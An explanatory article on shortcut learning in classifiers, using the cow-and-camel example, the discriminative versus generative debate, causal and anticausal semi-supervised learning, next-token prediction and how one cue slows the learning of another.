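# Can a classifier succeed while learning little about its inputs?

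## Predicting labels and modelling inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories called labels. In machine learning, engineers collect correctly labelled examples and adjust a model until its answers match the labels, instead of writing the rule by hand. They then measure the model's accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples they held back. Training of this kind checks only whether the labels are right, so a model may reach high accuracy while learning very little about what the things in its inputs are like.

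The usual example is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs where most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

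This thought experiment has a real source. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image-tagging service for three photographs of cows, one in a pasture and two at the seaside. The top label for the pasture photograph was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The top five labels for one seaside photograph included water and beach but no animal, and the closest label for the other was "mammal". Three pictures are too few to show how often such failures happen, but they show that a working product can fail in this way.

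### Inputs, labels and their probabilities

X is the input and Y is the label. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a classifier detects only the background of a photograph, and that 90% of the animals in 1,000 invented photographs are in their usual surroundings.

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Camel | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

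The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of each pair of input and label. The probability of grass and a cow is 540/1,000, or 0.54. The input distribution, P(X), gives the probability of each input regardless of label. Dividing the column totals by 1,000 gives 0.58 for grass and 0.42 for sand. The conditional distribution, P(Y|X), gives the probability of each label given the input. Among the 580 grass photographs, 540 show cows, so P(cow|grass) is 0.93, while P(cow|sand) is 60/420, or 0.14. Reading along a row instead of down a column gives P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within a class. For example, P(grass|cow) is 540/600, or 0.90.

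Bayes' rule connects the last two quantities:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

For a cow on grass this is 0.90 × 0.60 / 0.58, which is 0.93 again.

The joint distribution also splits into two factors, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), and either factor can change while the other stays the same. If the photographer doubles the number of grass pictures and keeps the same mix of animals in them, P(grass) rises from 0.58 to 0.73 but P(cow|grass) remains 0.93. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, built his general model of learning on this split. A "generator" draws inputs from a fixed, unknown distribution, a "supervisor" labels each one according to an unknown conditional distribution, and the learning machine has to approximate the supervisor's response. The machine doesn't have to reproduce the generator to do this, and a short proof confirms that a learner can leave P(X) out.

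The difference between modelling P(X) and modelling P(Y|X) hardly matters with two backgrounds, but it is enormous with real images. The network that Beery and colleagues trained took pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 89,000 pixels each. A model of P(X) must give a probability to every possible combination of pixel values, while a model of P(Y|X) for two animals only has to give one probability per picture.

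### Training for the label

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each training example, the network outputs a probability for every label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns 0.93 to "cow" and 0.07 to "camel", the loss is about 0.07 when the animal is a cow and about 2.7 when it is a camel. The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

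In the invented photographs, a model that ignores the picture and always answers "cow, 0.60" has an average loss of 0.67. A model that uses only the background has a loss of 0.32, and a perfect classifier would have a loss of zero, so the background alone removes more than half of the loss. The more strongly background and animal are correlated, the less a model gains by also using the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned the cow and camel story into a numerical test problem in which background and animal agree in 95, 97 or 99% of examples, depending on the environment. It also scaled the numbers that describe the animal to a hundredth of the size of those that describe the background. At 99% agreement, with equal numbers of cows and camels, a background-only model would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.06. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*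 (2021) likewise explains that a network would come to rely on background colour because the signal is very easy to use and relying on it barely raises the loss.

A model trained only to predict the label from the input is a discriminative model. A generative classifier instead learns P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and how common each class is, then picks the label by Bayes' rule. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares the two approaches using their standard examples, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Both approaches would give identical answers on the table above, but they differ when the inputs are complicated, because the generative classifier then has to model a lot that may be irrelevant to the label.

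### When conditions change

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right. Its accuracy on new photographs from the same source, called in-distribution accuracy, should also be about 90%. But on a fresh set with the same number of each animal and half of the cows on beaches, the rule's score falls to 66%. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Even before the shift, the average hides the fact that the rule is wrong about every cow on sand. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which for this rule is zero before and after the shift.

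In this example, the background is a shortcut feature, which many papers call a "spurious feature". It predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change. A core feature, such as the animal's face, shape or body colour, is a property that the task is meant to depend on and that keeps predicting the label. Formal definitions of a shortcut differ, but most reflect the intuition of Arjovsky and colleagues that a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

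Grass is a good predictor of cows in a single pooled dataset, but the pooled data can't show whether that link is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that if 80% of cows stand on pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference suggests that the link is unstable. Engineers commonly shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which hides this difference.

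A classifier's error rate on real photographs can more than double when the location changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement) in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. The species and region stayed the same, but the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

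It would be tempting to put the whole gap down to memorised backgrounds, but a further test complicates this. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, error fell to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones, so the new locations still had more than twice the error. Lighting, camera angle and the scenery left inside the box may all contribute. The experiment establishes that in-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. It does not isolate the feature responsible. (The photographs remain in use: *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife recognition model on them together with pictures from the African savanna.)

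Methods that mark which parts of an image raised the score for a label give more direct evidence about particular features. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) includes one such map for a photograph of a land bird against water, which the model had labelled a waterbird because it was relying on the water.

### Three meanings of "learning how inputs are generated"

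People who say a classifier has not learned how its inputs are generated may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a model without the others being true.

Learning about the inputs may mean learning their density, P(X). A model of this density can distinguish an ordinary photograph from a very unusual one, and can in principle produce new photographs by sampling. It need not contain deep knowledge of the inputs to do so. Vapnik describes a method called Parzen windows, which places a small bump of probability around each training example and averages the bumps. Given enough data, the result approaches the true density for a very wide class of problems. Yet the model consists only of stored examples and a bump width, and contains no description of an animal.

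They may instead mean the causal process, the mechanism that produced the data. For the photographs this includes the farmers who put cows on grass and the photographers who chose where to stand. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical case, in which the target Y is a quantity to estimate instead of a category. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

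X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1). With σ² = 10 these are 0.09 and 0.91, so the prediction depends almost entirely on X₂, an effect of Y. This is the right prediction to use as long as nothing disturbs the mechanism. But if someone sets X₂ to one million, Y does not change, and the prediction jumps to about 909,000. The rule that uses only X₁, with a weight of 1, is less accurate in ordinary conditions but is unaffected by the intervention.

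Even perfect knowledge of the distribution would not have revealed the problem in advance. When the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve), equations with the causal arrows reversed can produce exactly the same joint distribution, and the two mechanisms differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. So a person could know how probable every input is, and even every pair of input and label, without knowing the causal process.

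The remaining possibility concerns internal features, the quantities that a network computes between the pixels and the label. These might record an animal's position, size and shape even if the network cannot estimate how probable the picture is and has no model of how it was produced. They might also contain far more information than the final answer uses. For example, a network could represent the length of a camel's legs in its middle layers but base its label almost entirely on the sand. A proof that classification does not require P(X) therefore doesn't settle whether a trained network's features are rich or poor. Even if they are shown to be rich, the network may not rely on the right ones.

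### Whether to model the inputs first

Researchers disagreed about whether a classifier should begin by modelling its inputs long before the cow and camel example became popular. Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against it. His principle for working with limited data was to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Estimating probability densities is the more general problem, because the densities can be used to answer almost any statistical question about the data, including how to classify it. It is also ill-posed, meaning that a small error in the data can produce a large error in the solution, so a good estimate takes many observations. Learning a decision rule is a narrower problem, and a reasonable number of examples is often enough.

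Vapnik's illustration uses two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions in n dimensions. Someone who estimates both densities and derives the rule from them gets a quadratic formula with n(n+3)/2 coefficients, or 33,152 for a 16-by-16 image (n = 256). The formula also depends on the inverses of the estimated covariance matrices (tables of how the input values vary together), and small errors in those make the rule much worse. A linear rule needs only about n parameters, and according to Vapnik, people use one in practice even when they know that the ideal rule is quadratic. He argues that a learner with few examples should not use them to estimate the structure of the inputs, even though that structure may be useful.

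In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006, printed in 2007), Hinton argued that discriminative training "ignores the structure in the input", which is a mistake when hidden variables account for that structure and the label depends on them more simply than on the pixels. In a set of dog pictures, the dog's position, size, shape and colour explain the complicated correlations among pixels, and some of these variables predict the label very well. He also argued that a label can convey at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 3.3 bits for the ten digits, whereas the image contains much more information. It therefore makes sense to let the images determine most of the features and to use the labels for the final adjustment.

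Hinton tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Three layers of feature detectors first learned from the images alone, each layer modelling the activity of the one below. Ordinary training with labels then fine-tuned the network. The error rate was about 1.12%. The best published result for ordinary training under the same restrictions was 1.6%, and support vector machines, which Vapnik had helped to develop, reached 1.4%. Hinton's own network without the first stage made 227 errors, or 2.27%.

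Vapnik's and Hinton's positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Vapnik objected to estimating the density of the inputs as a step towards a decision rule. Hinton's first stage does define a probability distribution over images, but he wanted it for the features, and he conceded that generative models rarely beat good discriminative ones at discrimination. He also had a partial answer to the worry about scarce data, because the first stage needs no labels and unlabelled images are often plentiful. It is still disputed whether good classification depends on that first stage, and Hinton's own figures give evidence for both sides. Pretraining halved his network's errors, but without it the network still labelled 97.7% of the digits correctly. The lowest published error he could cite for a single method, 0.4%, came from a network that had not been trained to generate images. That network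 had built-in knowledge of image geometry and was trained on artificially distorted examples.

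## What the classification objective does and does not require

The proof that a classifier can leave P(X) out starts from the joint distribution. Taking the logarithm of P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) for a single example gives

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Statisticians often fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the observed data as probable as possible. Suppose that the parameters θ determine p(y|x) and a separate set, θ′, determines p(x). Over the whole training set, the quantity to maximise is

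Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) + Σ log p(xᵢ|θ′)

θ appears only in the left-hand sum and θ′ only in the right-hand sum, so the best θ does not depend on the model of the inputs, however bad that model is. Minka (2005) made this argument in a short note, *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*.

The invented table of cows and camels shows it in numbers. Let a be the model's P(cow|grass), b its P(cow|sand) and g its P(grass). The log-likelihood is

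540 log a + 40 log(1−a) + 60 log b + 360 log(1−b) + 580 log g + 420 log(1−g)

The terms in a are largest when a = 540/580, or about 0.93. Changing g from 0.58 to 0.01 would make the model predict backgrounds very badly, but the best values of a and b would not change.

Minka objected to describing "discriminative training" as a special method of fitting a generative model by maximising the probability of the labels given the inputs. He showed that ordinary maximum likelihood gives the same answer for a different model that allows θ and θ′ to differ. A generative classifier forces them to be equal, so the same parameters must describe both what cow photographs look like and which photographs show cows. Removing this constraint makes the model more flexible but increases uncertainty about its parameters. Ng and Jordan proved a version of this trade-off for naive Bayes and logistic regression.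 An ordinary neural classifier has no θ′. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative of the left-hand sum, averaged over the examples.

### Where errors count

P(X) still has some influence, because it determines how much each error matters. The expected loss of a classifier is

Σ P(x) × (expected loss at x)

with the sum running over all possible inputs. A sufficiently flexible model can minimise the loss at every input separately, and then the weights P(x) make no difference as long as they are above zero. A model that is too simple to fit P(Y|X) everywhere has to accept errors somewhere, and the weights decide where.

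Suppose a model must classify animals as camels or cows using a single weight cut-off, and that all the light animals are camels, all the medium ones are cows and all the heavy ones are camels. Every cut-off gets at least one group wrong, so the best rule gets only the rarest group wrong. If 50% of the animals are light, 30% medium and 20% heavy, the best rule labels everything above the light range a cow and is 80% accurate. If the shares of light and heavy animals are swapped, the best rule labels everything below the heavy range a cow. P(Y|X) is the same in both cases, so the change in P(X) alone changes the best rule. Even so, the model consists only of a cut-off and a direction, and nobody could recover the share of heavy animals from it.

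An input with zero probability contributes nothing to the expected loss. If the training photographs include no cows on beaches, two classifiers can have the same expected loss and disagree about every cow on a beach. The objective does not favor either one, and the difference appears only after a distribution shift.

### One useful input out of a hundred

In an extreme case, a classifier can succeed using very little of its input. Let X consist of 100 independent inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label Y equals the first input 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. The best possible classifier copies the first input, is 95% accurate and does not use the other 99.

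Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The whole input contains 100 bits. The label contains one bit, but 5% of the labels are flipped, and the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits

The label therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about a 100-bit input.

The result would be the same if the 99 unused inputs had structure to learn, unlike random coin tosses. They could follow any distribution, as long as they give no further information about the label. For example, if inputs 2 to 100 were all copies of a single coin toss, the full input would contain 2 bits instead of 100, but the best classifier and its score would stay the same. The unused inputs could also be the pixels of a photograph. Someone who examined only this classifier could not tell which of these distributions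 its inputs came from.

Hinton's limit on the information in a label rises from 1 bit for two classes to about 10 bits for 1,000. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) makes this point about ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training images. At 10 bits each, its labels together contain at most 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, which is slightly less than the size of eight uncompressed 256-by-256 colour images.

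This ceiling applies only to the labels. Every training step also uses the pixels, so a network may learn far more about its inputs than the labels require. A classifier that reports probabilities has to do more than name a class, but for two classes the requirement is still small, because a single number per input, P(Y=1|x), contains everything that bears on the decision. If someone replaced each photograph with the true value of that number, a classifier could still reach the lowest possible error rate.

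### Right answers from a wrong model of the inputs

A generative classifier does have to model its inputs, so its high accuracy might seem to be evidence of a good model. Li and colleagues give a construction in an appendix that shows why this inference fails. Take any generative classifier p(x|y) and any unrelated distribution p_other(x), and mix them:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1−λ) p_other(x)

The added term is the same for every class, so subtracting one class's density from another's cancels it and leaves λ times the original difference. The class with the highest p(x|y) therefore also has the highest p̃(x|y). With λ = 0.01, 99 out of 100 samples from the new model come from the unrelated distribution, but the model still assigns each input to the same class as the original.

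The added term cancels only if the classes are equally common. A generative classifier picks the class with the highest p(x|y) × p(y), where the prior p(y) is how common the class is. If the priors differ, the added term favours the more common class. In the cow and camel table, the original scores for a sand photograph are 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for "cow" and 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 for "camel". If λ is 0.1 and p_other gives grass and sand a probability of 0.5 each, the mixed probabilities of sand are 0.46 for cows and 0.54 for camels. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.28 for "cow" and 0.22 for "camel". The classifier now labels every photograph "cow", and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. With equal priors, it would still label sand photographs "camel".

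The construction no longer needs the condition if p_other puts all its probability on images that never occur in the data, such as television static. On real photographs, the added term is zero and every class score is multiplied by the same factor λ, so the decisions stay the same whatever the priors. A generative classifier can therefore be as accurate as before while nearly everything it generates is static.

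Milder cases occur in practice. Li and colleagues found that an image generator used to classify hair colour reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the classes, while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. However, accuracy rose as the generator improved.

Naive Bayes, the generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's comparison, is an older example of a poor model that makes good decisions. It treats the attributes of an input as independent within each class and multiplies their separate probabilities. This assumption is rarely true, but the method often works well. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, explained that accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest estimated probability. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.51 and 0.49 and naive Bayes estimates them as 0.99 and 0.01, the estimates are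 very poor, but the decision is still the best one available.

Their worked example has two equally common classes, + and −, and three attributes, A, B and C. B is an exact copy of A, so naive Bayes counts the evidence from A twice. Suppose A alone gives + a probability of 0.8 and C alone gives it 0.3. The correct calculation compares 0.8 × 0.3 with 0.2 × 0.7 and gives + a probability of 0.63. Naive Bayes compares 0.8² × 0.3 with 0.2² × 0.7 and gives 0.87, which is overconfident but leads to the same decision. With 0.7 from A and 0.2 from C, the correct probability is 0.37 but naive Bayes gives 0.58, so it chooses the wrong class. Over all possible pairs of these probabilities, naive Bayes and the correct rule disagree in slightly under 10% of cases.

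The same model is much worse at describing the inputs. A and B never differ, but if A is 1 in 80% of the examples of class +, naive Bayes implies that they differ in 32% of those examples.

Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with other methods on 28 data sets. It was more accurate than C4.5, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 19 of them and less accurate on nine, with average accuracies of 79.1% and 77.2%. The strength of the dependence between attributes explained only about 4% of the variation in its advantage over C4.5. But a false model of the inputs can also reduce accuracy. On a set of chess endgames, naive Bayes scored 88.0% and C4.5 scored 99.2%. Naive Bayes also gets some simple rules wrong even with complete data. If the label is positive whenever at least 8 of 25 attributes are true, naive Bayes will wrongly label every example with 6 or 7 true attributes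 as positive.

A standard inequality describes the relationship between estimated probabilities and errors in the two-class case. Let η(x) be the true P(Y=1|x) and η̂(x) the model's estimate, and suppose that the model answers 1 when its estimate is above one half. Where its answer differs from the best answer, the extra probability of error is twice the distance from η(x) to one half. Since η̂(x) lies on the other side of one half, the distance from η(x) to η̂(x) is at least as large. Averaging over the inputs gives

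excess error ≤ 2 × average of |η(X) − η̂(X)|

where the excess error is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible one. A model whose probabilities are off by 0.02 on average makes at most four percentage points more errors than the best classifier. P(X) enters only through the average, in its usual role of deciding where errors count.

Low excess error does not imply accurate probability estimates. If a model estimated 0.99 at every input where the true probability was 0.51, the bound would allow an excess error of 96 percentage points, but the actual excess would be zero. A similar inequality bounds a generative classifier's excess error by the total error in its class distributions. An accurate model of the inputs within each class, together with accurate priors, is therefore enough for good classification but not necessary for it.

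### How many examples each task needs

Vapnik's advice to avoid the more general problem has a counterpart in results on sample size. For classification into two classes, the number of examples a learner needs depends largely on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "cow if the weight is above t" can give a single animal either label, but they cannot call the lighter of two animals a cow and the heavier one a camel, so their VC dimension is 1. In their summary of the theory in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, Lechner and Ben-David (2023) state that a set of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the dimension fixes the learning rate up to constant factors. The guarantee holds for every input distribution,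 so the learner doesn't need to know anything about P(X).

The 100-input problem shows how few examples this can take. Suppose the learner considers only the 100 rules that each copy one input, which together have a VC dimension of 6. Among 50 labelled examples, the first input will match the label about 47 or 48 times and each of the others about 25 times. The probability that any of the other 99 matches 40 times or more is about 0.1%, so 50 examples are nearly always enough to find the right rule. Learning P(X) with no assumptions about its form would take on the order of 10³⁰ examples, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs.

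This comparison is slightly unfair, because it restricts the classifier to a short list of rules and leaves the distribution free. But a difference remains when both are free. Some classification methods, such as nearest-neighbour voting with a suitably growing number of neighbours, approach the lowest possible error rate for every distribution of numerical inputs and labels as the data accumulate, though they may do so very slowly. No method can do the same for distributions under the usual strict measure of error. That measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Devroye and Györfi (2002) present a theorem that for any method of estimating distributions there is some distribution on which its total variation error stays above 1/4 at every sample size. (The Parzen windows that Vapnik described converge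 because they assume that the distribution has a density, and the theorem also allows distributions without one.)

Lechner and Ben-David proved that no equivalent of the VC dimension exists for learning distributions, after researchers had looked for one for decades. A dimension is a whole number, so it can distinguish only a countable list of curves for how the required number of examples grows as the learner demands more accuracy. For any such list, there is a learnable family of distributions whose required number of examples eventually outgrows every curve on it.

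Some distributions are still easy to learn. Someone who knows that the data follow a bell curve can estimate it from a few dozen examples. In *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, Tewari (2025) also points out that the result covers only total variation and leaves room for a measure that varies with the desired accuracy. The contrast between inputs and labels is also only partial, because Lechner and Ben-David show that no dimension describes classification when the input distribution is known to belong to a restricted family. The simple theory of classification applies when the learner assumes nothing about P(X).

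### When unlabelled inputs help

The factorisation argument implies that if θ and θ′ are separate, even a million unlabelled photographs are useless for estimating P(Y|X), because they affect only the estimate of θ′. Semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, often works, but it can do so only if something connects P(X) to P(Y|X).

In Minka's formulation, a prior belief links θ and θ′, so when unlabelled inputs change the estimate of θ′, they also change the estimate of θ. If the prior forces the two to be equal, the result is an ordinary generative classifier. A looser link gives a model between a generative and a discriminative classifier.

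The most common connection is the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs in the same dense group tend to have the same label. Suppose a learner has two labelled examples on a numerical scale, one of class A at 1 and one of class B at 9. With no other information, it would put the boundary halfway between them, at 5. It then receives a thousand unlabelled examples, which fill the ranges from 0 to 6 and from 8 to 10, with none in between. If each group has one label, the boundary belongs in the gap, and moving it to 7 corrects the answers for everything between 5 and 6.

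The same assumption can also make a classifier much less accurate. In the version of the 100-input problem where inputs 2 to 100 copy one coin toss, the data form two distinct clusters, one with 99 zeros and the other with 99 ones. These clusters are unrelated to the label, so a learner that put its boundary between them would be right 50% of the time, while one that copied the first input would be right 95% of the time.

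*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to predict when unlabelled data should help. It relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed. If X causes Y, then P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so learning more about P(X) should reveal nothing about P(Y|X).

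If Y causes X, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X|Y). P(X) is then built from both of them:

P(X) = Σ P(X|Y) × P(Y), summed over the labels

P(X|Y) and P(Y) determine both P(X) and, through Bayes' rule, P(Y|X), so observing P(X) narrows them down and can reveal something about P(Y|X). For example, patients with a disease that causes distinctive symptoms will form a visible cluster before anyone diagnoses them. Researchers call prediction from effects to causes "anticausal". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives predicting breast cancer from laboratory measurements as an example of an anticausal task, and predicting house prices from neighbourhood features as an example of a causal one.

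*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives a more formal version using a measure of the dependence between P(X) and P(Y|X). If the measure is zero in the causal direction, it is strictly positive in the anticausal direction. The same paper notes that some older theory fits the pattern without mentioning causes. For example, a well-known theorem on learning from unlabelled data assumes that the predictors are independent given the label, as one would expect if the label causes them and nothing else links them. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the causal account is also consistent with the assumptions researchers usually make to justify semi-supervised learning.

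The 2012 results are in line with expectations, but the evidence is thin. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted data sets for predicting numerical quantities into causal and anticausal ones and compared semi-supervised with ordinary regression. On the seven data sets they judged anticausal, adding unlabelled inputs reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven data sets). On the nine they judged causal, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523). The researchers had to decide the causal direction themselves, and a high p-value on nine data sets can't establish that unlabelled inputs have no effect. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* adds some support, as it found the same pattern in a decipherment experiment and in a review of published language studies.

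The independence principle is an assumption that can be false. If a doctor chooses doses in the range where a drug works, the distribution of the cause depends on the mechanism, so the doses alone would reveal something about the drug's effect. Many tasks also mix the two directions. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) consider predicting a disease from both risk factors, which cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. They argue that the useful information is in how the symptoms are distributed given the risk factors, rather than in the distribution of all the inputs.

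Even where X causes Y, unlabelled inputs can help a model that is too simple. In the weight example, one labelled animal from each group and a thousand unlabelled ones would show which group is rarest, and therefore which cut-off is best. This is consistent with the causal argument, because the unlabelled animals show only where errors matter most and add nothing to what is known about P(Y|X).

For photographs, the causal direction depends on what the label records. A label that records which animal stood in front of the camera is a cause of the pixels, whereas one that records what an annotator wrote after seeing the picture is an effect of them. Hinton's digits fit the anticausal reading, since the digit a person intends to write determines the pen strokes, and learning from the images before the labels halved his network's errors. Such gains are not automatic. When Li and colleagues also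 trained a classifier of online comments to predict P(X), its accuracy barely changed.

### Next-token prediction

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each prediction is a classification in which the labels are the vocabulary, and the loss is the same cross-entropy that image classifiers use. Yet the model learns a distribution over its inputs and can write new text by sampling from it, which seems at first to contradict the factorisation argument.

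The explanation is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × P(x₃|x₁,x₂) × …

Suppose a model gives "cows" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of a text, "eat" 0.2 after "cows", and "grass" 0.3 after "cows eat". Its probability for the three words together is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0006. The losses at the three steps are 6.6, 2.3 and 1.7 bits, which add up to 10.7 bits, or −log₂ 0.0006. Minimising the total classification loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the text. Each step models only a conditional distribution, but every input token was a label at an earlier step, so the total loss covers the whole text.

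The labels can carry a correspondingly large amount of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each label carries up to 15.6 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies up to 15,600 bits. If a classifier only has to decide whether the same text is toxic, the label supplies at most one bit.

In the 100-input problem, the label classifier was the same whether all 100 inputs were independent coin tosses or inputs 2 to 100 were copies of a single toss. A model trained to predict each input from the ones before it would have a minimum total loss of 100 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. It could reach 2 bits only by learning that inputs 2 to 100 are copies.

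The guarantee comes from the loss, not from accuracy. Suppose two tokens are possible, with true probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, as in the example from Domingos and Pazzani. The model picks the more likely token as often as a perfect model would, but its average loss is 3.3 bits instead of 1.0. Tewari explains that over a long text, the average loss per token under the true distribution settles at a value called the entropy rate, provided that the source of the text is statistically stable. A model that has learned the distribution will come close to that value. As discussed earlier, however, learning a distribution is different from learning the causal process behind it, and this is also true for text.

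Modelling P(x) this way lets us both compute the probability of any given text and generate new texts. Tewari describes artificial distributions that allow only one of these to be done efficiently. Some are easy to sample from but have probabilities that no efficient method can compute, while others have probabilities that are easy to compute but cannot be sampled from efficiently. These examples rely on standard assumptions about which computations are infeasible.

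The position of the label determines what such a model learns. If the class label comes at the end of the text, as one more token to predict, the model learns P(x) from the text and P(y|x) from the last step. If the label comes at the beginning, every later prediction depends on it, and the product of the token probabilities is P(x|y). Li and colleagues built a generative classifier for text by putting the label first. To classify a comment, they ran the model once with each possible label in front and chose the label that gave the comment the lowest total loss.

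A model may also receive an input that it never has to predict. Suppose engineers train a network to answer questions about images and compute the loss only on the answers. The product of the token probabilities is then P(answer | image, question), which includes no probability for the image. If the question is whether the picture shows a cow, each picture supplies at most one bit of supervision, and a network can predict most of the labels by detecting grass. The network may write fluent answers because it learned the distribution of text in earlier training, but this objective does not train it to model the distribution of images. To model the images as well, the engineers would have to train the network to predict them, for instance by converting each picture into tokens and including those tokens in the loss.

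## Experiments with two competing cues

The classification objective lets a model ignore most of its input, but a trained network may not do so. Researchers study this by building a data set in which two cues each predict the label, training a network on it, and testing the network on examples where the cues disagree. Its answers show which cue it follows.

A common example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. The label records whether a handwritten digit is below five, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network using only the digit can score at most 75%. Each digit is coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network on these images with ordinary cross-entropy. It scored 91.1%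 in training and 23.7% on the test, whereas a network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test.

The network clearly followed colour, but it had good reason to. In the training data colour agreed with the label more often than the digit's shape did, so even a perfect learner would have sided with colour when the two conflicted. (The network also did some memorising, since no rule based on colour and shape could have scored above 90% in training.)

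A shortcut can also be very small. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike to the first reading of every training series in one of two classes, but left the test series unchanged. On GunPoint, a set of movement recordings with 150 readings each, the spike reduced a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%, about what it would get by giving every series the same answer. The spike clearly affected at least 24 of the 40 data sets tested. But the spike predicted the class perfectly during training, and colour in Colored MNIST was a better predictor than the digit, so neither experiment shows what a network does when the core feature predicts the class as well as the shortcut does, or better.

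### How one cue slows the learning of another

Part of the answer lies in the loss function. Write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and let the network output a score f whose sign is its answer. The margin, m = y × f, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The probability that the network gives to the correct label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the cross-entropy loss, which is also called the logistic loss in this case, is −log p. The slope of this loss determines how hard a training example pushes on the network's score, and its size is 1 − p. At a margin of 0 the push is 0.5. At a margin of 5 it is about 0.007.

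Now suppose a model adds up two cues that both match the label: a shortcut with values 10 and −10, and a core feature with values 1 and −1. Each training step changes a cue's weight in proportion to the size of the cue, so the shortcut's weight grows ten times as fast. That weight also multiplies an input ten times as large, so the shortcut's contribution to the margin grows 100 times as fast. By the time the shortcut contributes 5 to an example's margin, the core feature contributes 0.05. The push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so the model now learns the core feature from that example about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

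Examples in which the shortcut misleads still produce large gradients. Suppose the shortcut is right in 95 of 100 examples and contributes 5 to the margin when right and −5 when wrong. The gradient magnitudes then sum to 0.64 for the 95 examples and 4.97 for the other five. The total is 5.6, compared with 50 at the start of training, so the network learns the core feature about nine times more slowly than it did at the start. If the shortcut were right in every example, learning would be 75 times slower. Almost 90% of the remaining gradient comes from the five misleading examples, which the network can fit either by learning the core feature or by memorising them.

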